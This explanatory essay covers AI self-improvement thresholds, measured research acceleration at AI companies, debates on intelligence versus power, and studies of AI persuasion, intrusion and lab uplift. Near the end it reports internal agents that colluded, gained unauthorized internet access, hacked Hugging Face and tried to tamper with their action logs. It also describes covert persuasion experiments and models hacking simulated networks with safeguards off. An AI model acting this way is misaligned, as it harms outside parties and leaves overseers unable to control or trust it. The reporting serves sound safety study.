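A company could measure the saving by having people and AI models plan experiments for the same tasks, with the same coding agent carrying out all the plans. This would separate research judgement from programming skill. The tasks would have to include large models, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If large experiments were scarce, the company would need to predict which ideas would still work.

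### The 15 percent threshold

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the whole loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They follow an improvement once around it:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. They set r at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year.
2. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
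3. More capable systems increase research effort. This is the step with the least evidence.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 15 points must increase research effort at least tenfold, which requires continuous growth of about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

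The researchers then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown then that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency would increase research effort only 3.7 times, so the loop would get weaker with each cycle.

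The figure of 9 percent is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit. If Claude had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent per point. Making staff more productive also does not increase research effort by the same factor, because effort depends on compute as well. But an average over more than a year hides any recent rise, and the researchers believe the gain per point is increasing. Each new model now takes over more research work than earlier models did.

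The threshold itself depends on r. Putting the estimates from the first table into the same calculation gives the following:

| r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 0.83 (computer chess) | 19% |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 1.26 (computer vision) | 12% |
| 1.89 (language models) | 8% |

If r is 1.89, a gain of 9 percent would be enough. The calibration therefore shows that AI development is below the threshold on one reasonable set of assumptions, but not that it is safely below. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this work, conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

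An explosion might still be short after crossing the threshold, because AI systems may quickly run out of improvements to make in the parts of the work they are good at. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity. Research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Similarly, if training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call these short periods of fast progress "growth spurts".

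### What the companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how far they have automated their own research. At Anthropic, the share of approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

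OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

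None of these figures measures progress directly. Suppose a team still writes 100 lines of code a day, but its AI agents now add 400 more. AI writes 80 percent of the code, but the team has saved no time, and its research is faster only if the extra lines are useful. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

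Even useful code speeds up only part of research. If researchers spend 40 percent of their time programming and AI reduces that to zero, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 1.7 times. OpenAI makes the same point about its own data and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time. High-level planning still accounts for very little of what its agents write. Over six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher at the company reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more compute than before.

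People's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be wrong. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR asked experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be bad at judging their effect. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said that AI made them three times as fast at the median, but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Both answers can be right if people use AI for many tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as less important.

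In a separate review, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing may have affected the answers.

### Has progress sped up?

A more direct test is whether AI models are improving faster than before. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

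METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the factor fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models depended less than others on training aimed at the tests.

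METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for the rise from 1.2 to 2. According to Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Most of the gain came from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that AI is speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

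Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. In its public report in August, the company had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

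Faster progress also does not prove that a self-sustaining loop has started. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, before AI did much research. The change coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length, using a method that human researchers had developed. A new method can speed up progress for several years and then stop producing gains.

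*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures the strength of the loop with a number similar to the reproduction number of an infection. It compares how much an improvement in AI increases later research productivity with how much harder the next improvement becomes. The effects of a small improvement grow from one generation to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. A company can make faster progress by hiring more people or buying more computers without changing this number, and the number can pass 1 some time before anybody notices an acceleration.

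Burtsev also shows that companies can pass the threshold together when none would pass it alone. Suppose each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at a rival that learns from it. If the same is true of the rival, the total is 1.1, so progress at both accelerates. Researchers who measure only the feedback inside one company could miss this.

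### What the forecasters disagree about

Davidson and Houlden estimated in 2025 how large a software intelligence explosion would be if AI systems fully automated AI research. They put the chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years at about 20 percent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, and ten years is a ten-billion-fold gain. If each new model takes three months to train, a year allows four generations. Each would have to be about six times better than the last to reach the smaller gain, and about 300 times better to reach the larger one, which helps explain why the second probability is so much lower.

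Other forecasts also cover whether full automation will happen soon. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Even if Clark is right about automation, an explosion might not follow, because r might be too low.

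Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They think even full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously. Ege Erdil, whose estimate of r for computer chess was the lowest in the first table, expects automation to take longer.

People disagree about when research will be fully automated partly because they disagree about how far AI skills transfer from tasks with a clear score to the rest of research, including the search for major breakthroughs. Those who expect easy transfer will find full automation within a few years plausible, while those who think each new kind of work needs its own data will expect it to take longer.

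People also disagree about how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow self-improvement. Forethought expects clever researchers to get around much of the shortage. Erdil helped build GATE, an economic model of automation in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI research works the same way, the tasks that remain slow will limit total research output, however good AI becomes at the others.

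Companies could settle some of this by running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measuring how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could run a cheaper version by varying the number of AI agents. It could also ask its managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

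## What a limited but superior intelligence could achieve

Even a very strong self-improvement loop would produce a system with limits. The system would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and it could not forecast the weather months ahead. Some sceptics go further and conclude that a machine that cannot know everything cannot become very powerful.

People can steer an outcome without being able to predict each event along the way. Nobody who worked on the eradication of smallpox could predict where the next case would appear. Health workers searched for outbreaks, vaccinated the people around each patient and searched again, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

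The same history also shows that knowledge can take a long time to become power. People had the central idea for eradicating smallpox in 1796, when Edward Jenner tested his vaccine, but the last natural case occurred 181 years later. Eradication also required a vaccine that would keep in hot climates and governments willing to pay for the campaign. How much a superior intelligence could achieve depends on what a task requires besides intelligence.

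### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that most problems require much more than intelligence. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no system could work out how the human body ages just by reading all the existing literature, because researchers have not yet collected the necessary data. Cells also take days or months to respond to an experiment. Kelly thinks that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

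He thinks simulations do not remove the problem. A simulation can run faster than the process it models only because it leaves something out, and someone has to check it against the real process, which cannot be hurried.

Kelly is right about many experiments, but he overstates the case. Leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers can calculate a century of eclipses in seconds because they can ignore almost everything about the Moon except its shape and motion. AlphaFold also found a great deal in measurements that biologists already had. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly and denies only that the results would be instant, so his argument concerns the pace of progress, not how far it could go.

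Kelly also argues that animals can't be ranked on a single scale from stupid to clever, which resembles Chollet's objection to general intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody thinks it is smarter than a person. Engineers can't make one design the best at everything, and after two centuries of industry no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. Kelly therefore expects many kinds of AI, each better than people at some things. He also asks why human intelligence could not already be close to the maximum.

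Computers have shown that human ability was not the upper limit, at least in chess and Go. The limits of a single machine matter less when several are used together. A builder with a crane and a truck can put up things that no one could build by hand, although neither machine can do the other's job. In the same way, a company with many specialised AI systems could outperform its rivals in most of what they do, even if no one system were better than people at everything.

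### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions limit how quickly AI can change the world. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades. They treat improving AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products across the economy as separate stages, each with its own pace. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but many gained little until they redesigned their factories around the new motors, a change that took until the 1920s.

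One of their examples is a program from the company Epic to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came after doctors had acted. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly, and regulators often require this.

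Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better technology. AI is part of that technology, so people who use it become more powerful. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting contests of 2026, in which the best AI systems matched the best people, are consistent with the first prediction so far.

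Institutions can slow AI down more when people need their consent to use it. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic program, but criminals can use AI to break into its computers without its permission. Software also spreads more easily than electric motors did, because factories had to be rebuilt to use the motors. AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic without any comparable rebuilding.

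### A low threshold for "magic"

A 2025 essay, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, replies to a commenter who thought that a superintelligent AI could do nothing very strange. The essay accepts that no intelligence can override the laws of physics. But some people already do things that others would think impossible:

- Trevor Rainbolt correctly guessed that a photograph of plain blue sky came from Indonesia.
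- Stephen Wiltshire drew New York in great detail after twenty minutes in a helicopter.
- Magnus Carlsen played chess against ten people while blindfolded.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.

The essay argues that if human intelligence can do this much, a far greater intelligence could do things that surprise people even more. It might make a hostile person cooperative within minutes, or keep affecting the world from inside a sealed computer.

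Readers objected to nearly every example. They said that Rainbolt's video shows his best guesses and that he credits deliberate practice, that a camera can record a skyline, and that blindfold chess is easier for a strong player than it looks. Robbers surrounded by police, they added, often do best to give up, and Guzmán's brother ran the business while associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. One reader concluded that the examples show what people can do with experience in a narrow field, and that the only dangerous example has no convincing link to intelligence. Another offered a better example, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside.

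The need for practice is often a small obstacle for an AI system, because a computer can practise around the clock wherever someone can score the results. According to one reader, programs trained on Rainbolt's game have been far better than he is for years. An AI system could also combine skills that no person would have time to learn, though another reader replied that supposing it would acquire them all assumes most of the conclusion.

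Money and connections are harder to get by thinking. But the owners of AI systems often have plenty of both, and many give their systems access to accounts, computers and staff. One reader therefore expected the main danger to come from AI inside a corporation, which could hire people to do anything the AI couldn't. The essay doesn't show that intelligence alone is enough, and a handful of remarkable people can't show how much difference additional intelligence would make. Several experiments from 2026 measured this directly.

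### Persuasion in a single conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for the statement, and rated their agreement again. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

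The next table shows how much each group raised agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
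| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching sessions, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50 percent more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance.

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from the volume of its writing. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Speed, the simplest benefit of extra computing power, was thus enough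 to turn a draw with some of the world's best debaters into a clear win.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI system or to canvassers and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The result does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest, because participants could lose at most £1.

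The effects also faded. When the researchers asked people about the policies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A persuader with a lasting goal would have to keep returning, but one who needed only a single vote or signature could hold the conversation just before it.

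### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in experiments like these have agreed to sit through the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

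Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had a smaller effect partly because it raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never came across the subject. On the study's finer scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations overall. Velez and colleagues estimate that it was 0.068 among the people the chatbot reached, still less than a fifth of the 0.36 from one open conversation. The covert messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on the subject compared with 212 in the open ones.

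Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but it would also lose more customers and run a greater risk of exposure.

The study may understate what a determined company could do, because the instruction was deliberately mild and the researchers didn't train the models to persuade. It could also overstate it, because they paid people to use the chatbot and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. A shift of 1 point would turn a 51 to 49 result into a tie if it reached every voter, but the estimate for the yes-or-no vote is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

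Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion has had comparable effects outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use it. He treats this as evidence about whether progress on easily checked tasks will carry over to vaguer ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that influencing people may be harder in the real world than in an experiment. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that it isn't happening. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is stronger evidence because they knew exactly who had received the messages.

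### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has built a series of simulated company networks to measure what AI can do as an intruder. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to succeed on one of them, which was small and weakly defended. The hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Its designers also put it through a security review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

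The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This sharp change doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models are vastly more intelligent, because progress on tasks with many steps can look sudden.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

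The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally block such requests, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. No security team was watching the network, so the result shows what the models can do against defences that do not respond. A team that noticed the intrusion could have locked accounts or disconnected machines.

An earlier incident shows that AI agents can also break into a real company despite its defences. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of security tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. We can't tell from one incident how often such attacks would succeed.

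### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a less dramatic result from a biology trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to get help from AI models, while the rest had only the internet. Everyone attempted the same tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

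The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. By the formula for medical trials, researchers need about 430 people in each group to reliably tell a success rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent, and this trial had fewer than 80. The group with AI also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do. It also measured how well AI helps beginners, who have to carry out the advice themselves. A better model might give clearer instructions or spot a mistake in a photograph, but the beginner would still need a steady hand and several days for the cells to grow.

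### Where extra intelligence pays most

In these studies, AI succeeded most clearly when it could do the whole task itself on a computer. A model that finds a weakness in a network can exploit it immediately, but in the laboratory trial a beginner had to carry out every suggestion. This may change as robots improve.

Fast feedback also helped. A password works or fails within a second, and an intruder can immediately try something else. In a text conversation, a persuader can tell from each reply which arguments are working. But the covert chatbot could rarely continue a discussion like this, and a biologist may wait days to learn that an early step went wrong.

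A lead also matters more against a rival, as in chess. The AI in the persuasion experiments left many people unconvinced but still outperformed the debaters. If both sides use equally good AI, this advantage disappears. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that build the systems, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

Defenders can also use AI. Chan and colleagues expect that in computer security, new threats and new protections could both arrive at the speed of AI. Defenders may be worse off in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about institutions applies even in security. If an AI system can write a software fix in an hour but a hospital takes three months to install it, the hospital is exposed for those three months.

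The same difference in pace applies to the benefits. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Such a system might break into a drug company's computers in an afternoon but still need years to find out whether the company's new drug works.
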